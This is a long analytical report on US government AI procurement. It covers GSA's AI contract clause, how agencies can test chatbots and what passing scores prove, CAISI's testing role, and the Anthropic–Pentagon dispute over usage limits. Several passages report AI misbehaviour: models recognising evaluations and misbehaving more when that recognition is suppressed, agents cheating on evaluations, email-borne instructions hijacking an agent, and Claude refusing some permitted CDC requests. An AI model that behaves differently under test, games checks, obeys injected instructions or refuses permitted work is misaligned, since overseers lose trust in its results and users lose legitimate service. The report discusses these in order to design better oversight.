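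GSA removed most of this language. The final clause asks for reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), which collected the reactions, takes its title from a quotation by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been "both technically and contractually".

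If the agency asks, the vendor must still provide documents on how it tests for "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. The agency is also still allowed to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject views they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but thought the shorter text made that harder.

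A contracting officer can test accuracy fairly directly by asking the benefits chatbot questions with known answers, but has no comparable answer key for ideology. That makes the surviving phrase a poor basis for ending a contract, and a vendor would probably challenge a termination that relied on it.

The March draft banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, which could have excluded an American product for containing one foreign open-source library. The June draft replaced the ban with an assessment of the risks of foreign control. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a trade group for government contractors, welcomed the change but called the flow-down duties unworkable for makers of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights without signing a contract.

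The final clause exempts open-source components and fully open models from having the foreign-control terms passed down to them. A fully open model is one whose maker publishes the architecture, code and training data as well as the weights. Open-weight models are not exempt, but a developer that only posts its weights online handles no government data and so probably isn't a subcontractor to whom the terms would apply.

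GSA also cut a March term that barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies, as Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains. GSA didn't do everything commenters wanted. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule, and PSC asked for a phased timeline and lighter burdens on small firms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will in October that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

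### What the data terms protect

Much of the text covers the information that federal staff give the model. In the March draft, the government owned both the staff's questions and the model's answers. The vendor couldn't use them to train a model for anyone else or to plan its marketing. Its employees could read them only when strictly necessary, and the vendor had to log each occasion. The final clause lets firms that provide hosting, security or technical support see only the government data they need for that work.

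It also protects "government usage context", which can be sensitive even when no single record is. If staff at the benefits agency suddenly asked the chatbot hundreds of questions about fraud by one type of landlord, anyone who saw the pattern could guess that an investigation had begun. Tillipman had proposed a similar test in July, which asks whether information arises from government use and whether it reveals, alone or in combination with other information, how the government operates.

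At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete the data and any custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights", which are copies of a model trained further on the agency's material. Zava notes that the vendor must also document the deletion. These terms reduce the risk that the agency's secrets leak, but they don't address what the model could help an outsider do.

### The seven-day and 72-hour notices

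The vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases biased output, or reduces the model's performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

The seven-day notice period begins when the vendor identifies the problem. Suppose a developer updates the benefits chatbot on March 1 and discovers on March 20 that the new version reveals applicants' details more readily. The developer can meet the deadline by sending the notice on March 27. By then, the agency has used the weaker version for nearly four weeks. The March draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor brought in a new service provider, but it did not require the same for weaker guardrails.

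The vendor also decides, at least at first, whether the change is material, and the clause gives no threshold. If the chatbot used to block 98% of attempts to extract private details and now blocks 95%, the share of attempts that succeed has more than doubled, but a vendor could describe the difference as small. A vendor that doesn't test its updates may not identify any changes. Careful vendors will therefore send more notices than careless ones, so an agency would be wrong to treat a lack of notices as a good sign.

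Reporting is harder for resellers because they can report only what the developer tells them, and a developer that handles no government data may have no duty under the clause to tell them anything.

The 72-hour deadline applies to different events in the March version and the final clause. In March, it covered security incidents as defined by federal information security law, such as a break-in that exposes government data. Contractors had 72 hours after discovering a confirmed or suspected incident to notify the contracting officer and file a form with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They then had to send daily updates until the incident was over and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the final clause gives contractors 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause.

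If the cloud company trains a model on applicants' records without permission, the reseller has 72 hours to report it. The seven-day period applies to an update that weakens guardrails, which isn't necessarily a violation. The vendor's failure to give notice within that period could itself be a material violation and trigger the 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would apply if a criminal used the public version of the same model to attack a hospital, since no one would have touched government data or broken the contract.

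### What "reasonable efforts" means

The final clause requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and access to successor models, and "best efforts" on supplying test tools and vetting subcontractors. A vendor that promises reasonable efforts has to try as hard as a sensible firm in its position would, but it can fail and still comply. American courts often treat "best efforts" much the same way, although it sounds stricter.

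To show a breach, the contracting officer usually needs to see the vendor's records of what it did. The March draft entitled the government to "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never written a safety report would not have had to produce one. The final clause lets a vendor rely partly on its subcontractors' word to show that it met its flow-down duties. It accepts their attestations as evidence of compliance, along with the flow-down terms and records of due diligence.

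An effort standard is sensible for accuracy, because no developer can promise that a language model will always answer correctly. The standard is harder to justify for successor models when the vendor is also the developer, because that company decides when to retire the old model. In that case, GSA could have required the 30 days outright and kept the softer wording for resellers and integrators.

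The final clause already treats those firms separately. If a third party retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and use best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on November 30. An integrator that used all five business days would have told its agency on October 7, leaving 54 days. That would have been enough for a full 30-day evaluation if the replacement was ready and someone had tests to run on it.

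Under the March draft, an agency and a vendor could agree to change the successor-access and guardrail-notice terms for a particular order, but not the testing and suspension terms. By the definition used here, only the testing and suspension terms would have been mandatory.

### The right to run tests

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. It can test the system as its own staff use it, and the vendor must use best efforts to provide the tools. The benefits agency could, for example, send the chatbot the same 300 questions every night, including 50 that try to extract another applicant's details. If failures suddenly rose, the agency would know that a guardrail had weakened, even if the vendor had not noticed.

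This is the strongest risk management term in the clause because the agency doesn't have to rely on the vendor's account, but its main weakness is that using it is optional.

The clause also covers a fairly narrow kind of test. Automated questions can show how often a known problem occurs, but they are worse at finding a new one, which may take a skilled person weeks of trying different approaches. The agency also tests the product with its safeguards switched on. If the chatbot refuses to help write malicious software, the agency learns that the refusal works on those questions, but not how much the underlying model could help someone who got around it.

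The agency can also inspect some of what the system does in normal use. When a chatbot searches files or takes several actions before it answers, the vendor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, including which sources and models the chatbot used. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An official could still use the summary to see that the chatbot based an answer about a filing deadline on last year's manual.

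Vendors disliked the secrecy of the tests. The June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret and charge a vendor for decommissioning if the contract ended badly. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, objected that a company might have to pay for failing a test it had never seen. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from tuning their models to the test, but the government has much less reason to withhold the failed answers afterwards. The March draft said only that the government "may" share results, and requiring it to share them would have helped vendors fix the problem.

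### A $4 million order

Suppose the benefits agency orders its chatbot directly from the developer for $4 million. An update weakens the filter that keeps one applicant's details from another. The developer discovers this and notifies the agency five days later, within the deadline. The agency suspends use the same afternoon. Under the earlier drafts, it would have had to point to an unresolved performance issue first.

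The contracting officer then gives the developer written notice of what is wrong and time to fix it. The developer restores the old filter, but the agency tests the chatbot and finds that it still leaks. The officer terminates for cause. Removing the chatbot costs $1.5 million, which covers exporting its records, disconnecting it from the case system and moving staff to another product. The cap is 25% of the order, so the developer pays $1 million and the agency pays the other $500,000. If removal had cost $600,000, the developer would have paid all of it.

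The hardest step is terminating for cause, because the officer has to identify a promise that the developer broke. The developer met the seven-day term by reporting the weaker guardrail on time. Here the agency could probably rely on the developer's duty to protect its data. If the update had instead made the chatbot more willing to explain how to write malicious software, the officer might find no broken promise in the clause, unless the order itself required the safeguard. The agency could still suspend use or end the contract for its own convenience. In that case it would normally pay the developer for work already done and could not recover its decommissioning costs under this term.

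The cap also depends on the price of the order, not on the harm or how heavily the agency relies on the model. In August 2025, GSA arranged for each agency to be able to buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. On a $1 order, the vendor would pay at most 25 cents of the decommissioning costs.

### What the clause leaves out

A developer can comply with the clause without testing whether its model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Neither GSA's March draft nor Will and Zava's accounts of the final clause describe a duty to run such tests. They also describe no duty to assess risks before releasing a model, to set a level of risk at which the developer would withhold it, or to name a person responsible for that decision. The March draft's security terms protected government data but did not require the developer to protect its model's weights from theft.

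The documentation terms in the March draft came closest to requiring risk management. They called for system documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, such as a model card, but did not require the vendor to follow the framework. Another March term required commercial efforts at "continuous improvement processes" to detect bias and illegal content, among other problems. The only method it specified was checking the system's outputs against verified facts, which would catch a wrong filing deadline but not a dangerous capability.

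One less noticed March term could have mattered more over time. It required vendors to use commercial efforts to ensure that, when the government asked, the AI system implemented "to the maximum extent possible" any OMB directives on AI issued during the contract. OMB could then have written a memorandum on dangerous-capability tests, and agencies could have asked existing vendors to comply. A vendor would have had good grounds to resist, since it would be agreeing in advance to rules not yet written.

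The guardrail notice doesn't fill the gap, because it applies only when safeguards get weaker. The clause sets no minimum for how strong they must be when the contract begins. If a model starts with almost no protection against misuse, its developer may never have to send a notice, because there is little protection to weaken.

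## How can a contract require testing of a model that keeps changing?

An agency that wants its chatbot's safeguards to meet a minimum standard has to write a test and a passing score into its own order. GSA's clause lets the agency run tests but doesn't specify what to test for, how often to test, or how many wrong answers are too many. A clause that requires "safety testing" is also too vague, because the phrase covers two quite different kinds of testing.

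### Fit for the job, or dangerous in general

A fitness test measures whether a system does the agency's job well enough. For the benefits chatbot, testers would ask about filing deadlines and try to extract other applicants' details. They would test the finished product, with its filters on and the agency's documents loaded, because that is what people will use. The result applies only to the use tested, since a chatbot that handles housing benefits well may handle veterans' pensions very poorly.

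A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could help someone do, such as break into a hospital's network or make a chemical weapon. Testers often use a copy with weakened safeguards to learn what an attacker who got past them would gain. Related tests examine the model's behaviour, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it or takes unauthorised actions.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The best model on the market may answer questions about deadlines almost perfectly and also be the most useful to a hacker, while a much weaker model may be no threat to hospitals but still tell applicants the wrong date. The two tests also require different expertise. Experienced caseworkers can write a good fitness test, but a benefits agency is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens would work.

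### Testing from solicitation to suspension

The agency should first define the harms as events that someone could count. "Gives an applicant a deadline later than the real one" is a better definition than "inaccurate answers" because two graders would usually agree on whether it had happened. It also separates a serious error from a mild one, since a deadline that is too early only makes the applicant hurry.

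In the solicitation, the agency asks bidders for test results and a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, safeguards and known weaknesses. The agency should ask which version the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, and how many attempts the model had at each task. These answers help the agency rule out weak bidders but will rarely cover benefits law.

The agency tests the finalists' products on its own cases before it awards the contract. It could take 600 past questions, remove personal details, have two caseworkers agree on the right answers and keep the set from the bidders. It should test every product on the same questions, in the configuration it plans to use.

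The agency should set the passing score before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever its favourite bidder achieved. Its existing service is a sensible reference point. If caseworkers give a wrong deadline in three conversations out of 100, a chatbot that does so in two is an improvement. The passing score for leaks of personal data should be far stricter.

After launch, staff grade a random sample of real conversations each week and check complaints and appeals for errors that the sample missed. The agency also repeats the full test whenever the system changes. The contract has to define a change broadly, because a new filter, rewritten hidden instructions or an added tool can alter the answers as much as a new model can. The agency needs scheduled retests as well, because a correct answer can become wrong even if the system stays the same, such as when Congress moves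 a deadline.

The agency can fit this testing into the 30 days of access to a successor model that GSA's clause provides, since grading 600 answers at five minutes each takes 50 hours. Graders should compare the old and new versions case by case. Even if both get 12 answers wrong, the new version's errors might all concern disabled applicants.

Finally, the contract specifies what happens after a failed test. The agency also needs a fallback, such as staff who can answer the questions instead, or it will hesitate to switch the chatbot off.

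The difference between a vague duty and a specific one is easiest to see side by side:

| Element | Vague duty | Specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "Appropriate safety testing" | 300 newly written attempts to extract another applicant's details |
| System | "The AI solution" | The version that applicants use, with its filters, instructions and documents |
| Tester | Not stated, so in practice the vendor | An evaluator whom the agency chooses |
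| Timing | "Periodically" | Before launch, every quarter, and within ten working days of notice of a change |
| Threshold | "Acceptable performance" | No leaks |
| Consequence | Not stated | The agency suspends use that day and pays nothing until a version passes |

A vendor could meet the vague duty by asking the chatbot 20 easy questions once a year. Under the specific duty, the contracting officer can check compliance just by counting leaks.

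### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the chatbot passes that test with no leaks in 300 attempts. Its true leak rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, each attempt has a 99% chance of going well, so the chance that all 300 go well is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. By convention, 95% confidence means ruling out any rate that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. This result therefore rules out rates of 1% and above, but not rates just below 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 leaks in a million uses.

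The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower, or zero. After a run with no failures, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. The agency needs about 3,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about three million to lower it to one in a million, which is too many for a benefits office to grade by hand. For very rare and very serious failures, it makes more sense to change the design. For example, a chatbot that can open only the file of the applicant it is talking to can't leak anyone else's, whatever the model outputs.

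A threshold of zero failures can also reject good products. A chatbot with a true leak rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, would still fail the 300-trial test about 26% of the time by chance. If the agency instead ran 628 trials and allowed two leaks, it would have the same assurance that the true rate is below 1%, but the good chatbot would fail less than 3% of the time. More trials therefore protect the vendor as well as the agency, so both have a reason to pay for them.

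This arithmetic depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent trials, because a chatbot that fails on one will probably fail on the rest. Running the same 300 questions every night for a month produces 9,000 results but still covers only 300 different questions.

It is even more important that the test cases resemble the conversations the chatbot will have in use. Suppose 4% of applicants have recently moved between states, and the chatbot gives half of them the wrong deadline. The overall error rate is then 2%, or 20,000 errors in a million conversations. If the test includes no one who has moved, it won't reveal this problem, whether it has 300 trials or 300,000. The best protection is to draw the cases at random from recent conversations, provided that the people who use the chatbot after launch resemble those who used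 the service before.

The calculation is also invalid for deliberate attacks, because attackers, unlike applicants, choose their questions to defeat the filter. An attacker with a method that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and can then share whatever worked. For misuse, the more useful measure is how much time and skill an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

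### Who should run the tests?

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Complete if it is the developer; a reseller may have no more than the agency | Knows the product, but seldom the agency's rules | Low, since it profits from a pass |
| Agency | Usually the finished product with its safeguards on | Knows its own cases; often has few evaluators | Doesn't profit from a pass, though the office that chose the product may want it to succeed |
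| CAISI | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, if the developer agrees | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Has nothing to sell, but relies on developers' cooperation and answers to political appointees |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the contract secures | Varies | Depends on who chooses and pays it |

No single tester is suited to every test. To test whether the model is fit for its intended use, the agency can write the cases and choose who runs them, so that the vendor doesn't grade itself. For dangerous capabilities, the agency has to rely on the developer or on a specialist with similar access to the model.

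The federal government's main specialist in testing AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI copies of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

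This is much better access than an ordinary buyer gets, but the agreements are voluntary and are not purchase contracts. NIST describes them as supporting "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no passing score or penalty for a bad result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the testing. An agency could therefore buy a CAISI-tested model without learning the results.

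CAISI also tests for different things. By the fall of 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, and its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses its national security evaluations on "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and also covers foreign models and their possible backdoors. The mission doesn't include checking whether a product suits a particular agency's work, so the benefits office would still have to test the deadlines itself.

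CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help run the center. In November, an Associated Press investigation in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) found that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These reports don't show that anyone has altered a test result, but they do mean that a contract relying on CAISI's findings would depend on an office that the White House can influence. Vendors who have quarrelled with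 the administration might reasonably object.

One alternative is an assessor that neither sells models nor makes policy. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government in secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the Defense Department already has contracts with these centres. Using them seems right for a handful of frontier models but would be excessive for every agency chatbot.

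### The testing framework under Executive Order 14409

The government set up a second route to pre-release testing in June 2026. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models".

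Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and the government choose those partners together. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models.

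According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, White House staff went over it with selected companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish it. The framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property during the 30 days, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that met officials, and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. However, Fortune's *Washington is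 keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A contracting officer can't do much with this. A solicitation can't require bidders to meet a threshold that most of them aren't allowed to see. "Covered" means only that a model is good enough at cyber operations for the government to want an early look, and the order doesn't require the developer to fix anything afterwards. The benchmark also leaves out biological weapons and the accuracy of benefits advice.

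The Congressional Research Service also warns that the process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake.

Some critics dispute that the framework is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* explains that the government wanted time for safety evaluations. In July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The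 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

They have a good case about the pressure on developers, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. But the secrecy is the bigger problem for a buyer. The government cleared GPT-5.6 without publishing a standard for it to meet, so an agency can't cite that clearance as evidence that the model passed any particular test.

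### Why a good score can mislead

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong result, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for people. The study did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, but Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides some evidence that it can. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

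The problem is worst for tests of deception or unauthorised action, where a model that detects signs of a test can behave well until the test ends. It matters less for routine questions about deadlines. The weekly sample of real conversations also helps because it contains none of the artificial clues found in tests.

Models can also cheat on tests, which is the subject of CAISI's post *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as searching the web or running code, might find the answer to a hacking exercise online instead of solving it, and its score would then overstate its skill. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the tester to keep a full log of the agent's actions and read at least some of it.

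A fixed benchmark stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale, because it can't distinguish a strong model from a far stronger one. This happened with Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that developers use to measure cyber skills. By Anthropic's figures, its Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved about 36% of them in February 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that September, with ten attempts at each exercise. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them, with 30 attempts. A five-year contract that names a particular capability benchmark could be left with a useless test within a year. The contract should let the agency replace the test while keeping its purpose and consequence fixed.

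A perfect score on a fitness test is less of a worry, as long as the vendor hasn't seen the questions, because a chatbot that gets every deadline right does what the agency wanted. NIST is trying to help keep test questions from vendors with a programme that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Results also depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, tested whether instructions hidden in material such as emails could hijack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the best new attack that expert testers wrote for the same agent worked 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

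A vendor that used only the existing attacks could have truthfully reported that the agent resisted 89% of them. If the benefits agency lets its chatbot read incoming email, its contract should therefore specify who writes the attacks, how much time and how many attempts they get, and which tools the chatbot can use during the test.

All of this takes skilled people, and governments don't have many. The Federation of American Scientists finds that standard state purchasing typically lacks the capacity to assess the risks of algorithms. The federal government has similar trouble with frontier models. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in June 2026 that the government had hired no experts to prepare for reviewing models, and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan's past role makes him hardly neutral, but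 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISI "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

Two caseworkers at a small agency can still catch a chatbot that gets deadlines wrong if they have 600 good questions, and they don't need access to the model's weights. But they can't tell whether the same model would help someone attack a hospital. If a contract requires them to test for that, they will probably submit a copy of the developer's own system card instead of testing the model themselves.

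## Can a contract weaken a model's safeguards?

A government can use a contract to require a vendor to remove a filter as well as to add one. Agencies that test their chatbots' safeguards usually want them to work, but governments sometimes want a model with fewer restrictions than the vendor offers. In early 2026, the Defense Department and GSA both tried to use contracts to remove restrictions.

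### Three kinds of restriction

People tend to call every restriction on a model a "guardrail", but restrictions work in different ways.

- A limit on use is a promise by the customer. The benefits agency might agree not to use its chatbot to track applicants' political opinions. Nothing in the software stops staff from doing it anyway, and the vendor may never find out.
- A trained refusal is part of the model. The developer trains the model to turn down certain requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe, and it will usually do so whatever the contract allows. A customer who wants the refusal gone normally needs the developer to make a different version.
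- A safeguard against malfunction stops the system from doing something that neither side wants. Examples are a filter that catches leaked personal data and a step at which a caseworker must confirm before the chatbot closes a claim.

These categories overlap. If the chatbot declines to decide a claim because half the documents are missing, that is a trained refusal, but its purpose is to prevent a mistake. A contract term that restricts refusals could easily apply to this one too.

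### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The fullest public account of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is Judge Rita Lin's August 27 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

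Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for this customer. By January 2026 its usage policy for defense work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick and attack a target without a person deciding to.

Both prohibitions limited how the department could use Claude, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring software that can intervene when it detects harmful activity. The monitor in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read, and it can't change how the model behaves.

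In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The order made the clause mandatory, at least for the officials, in order to remove restrictions.

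Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different main reason for each. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

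Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the district court, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotaged technology. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

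Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that does business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform, and the State Department and the Treasury also began ending their use of it.

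But the negotiations hadn't quite ended. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. The designation was based on a memo Michael himself had written, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9 and has so far won one case and lost the other.

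Lin struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the department's national security systems. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this to mean covert acts, which don't include openly insisting on a contract term. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, part of which the government had stopped defending. She stressed that the department could still choose another vendor.

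A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract's prohibitions covered a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions on AI regulation.

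The wording of the statutes probably explains some of the difference. The 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the government didn't have to portray Anthropic as an adversary.

The judges also had different kinds of restriction in mind. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. That concern is about trained refusals, and there is some evidence for it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. But the terms Anthropic had refused to drop were limits on use, which could not have shut anything down.

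The government answered that a company with strong moral views might quietly train those views into a later version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and pointed out that the department and its contractors test each new model before using it. The risk is real because testing can miss a rare behaviour, but it applies to every developer whose models the department can't fully inspect. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

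On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

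For now, the Defense Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of subcontracts for its work, while the ban on other agencies using it remains blocked. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not get the business back soon. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the department's plan to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks.

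### What OpenAI accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department could choose from many other vendors that had "never raised" such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said the department's law and policy already reflected both principles. OpenAI published excerpts of the contract, which let the department use its models for all lawful purposes within those rules. The company also said it would supply the models only through the cloud and keep control of its technical safeguards. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit language on surveillance of Americans.

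Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He runs a competitor and had just lost the customer, so his judgment deserves some caution. Anthropic's prohibitions applied even to lawful uses, but they depended on the department keeping its word. OpenAI's terms lean more on existing law and policy, so they add less protection where the law doesn't address a use. But a safeguard that OpenAI runs in its own cloud could block a request, which Anthropic's terms could not. If the department's main fear was that a supplier could interfere during an operation, the OpenAI arrangement doesn't obviously remove it.

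### The no-refusal term in GSA's draft

GSA's March draft, released a week after the president's order, would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause was meant for purchases across the government, so terms like those at issue in a dispute about weapons and surveillance would also have applied to a benefits chatbot.

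The licence would have overridden limits on use. If the chatbot's developer prohibited customers from predicting people's political views, the agency could still have done so for any lawful purpose.

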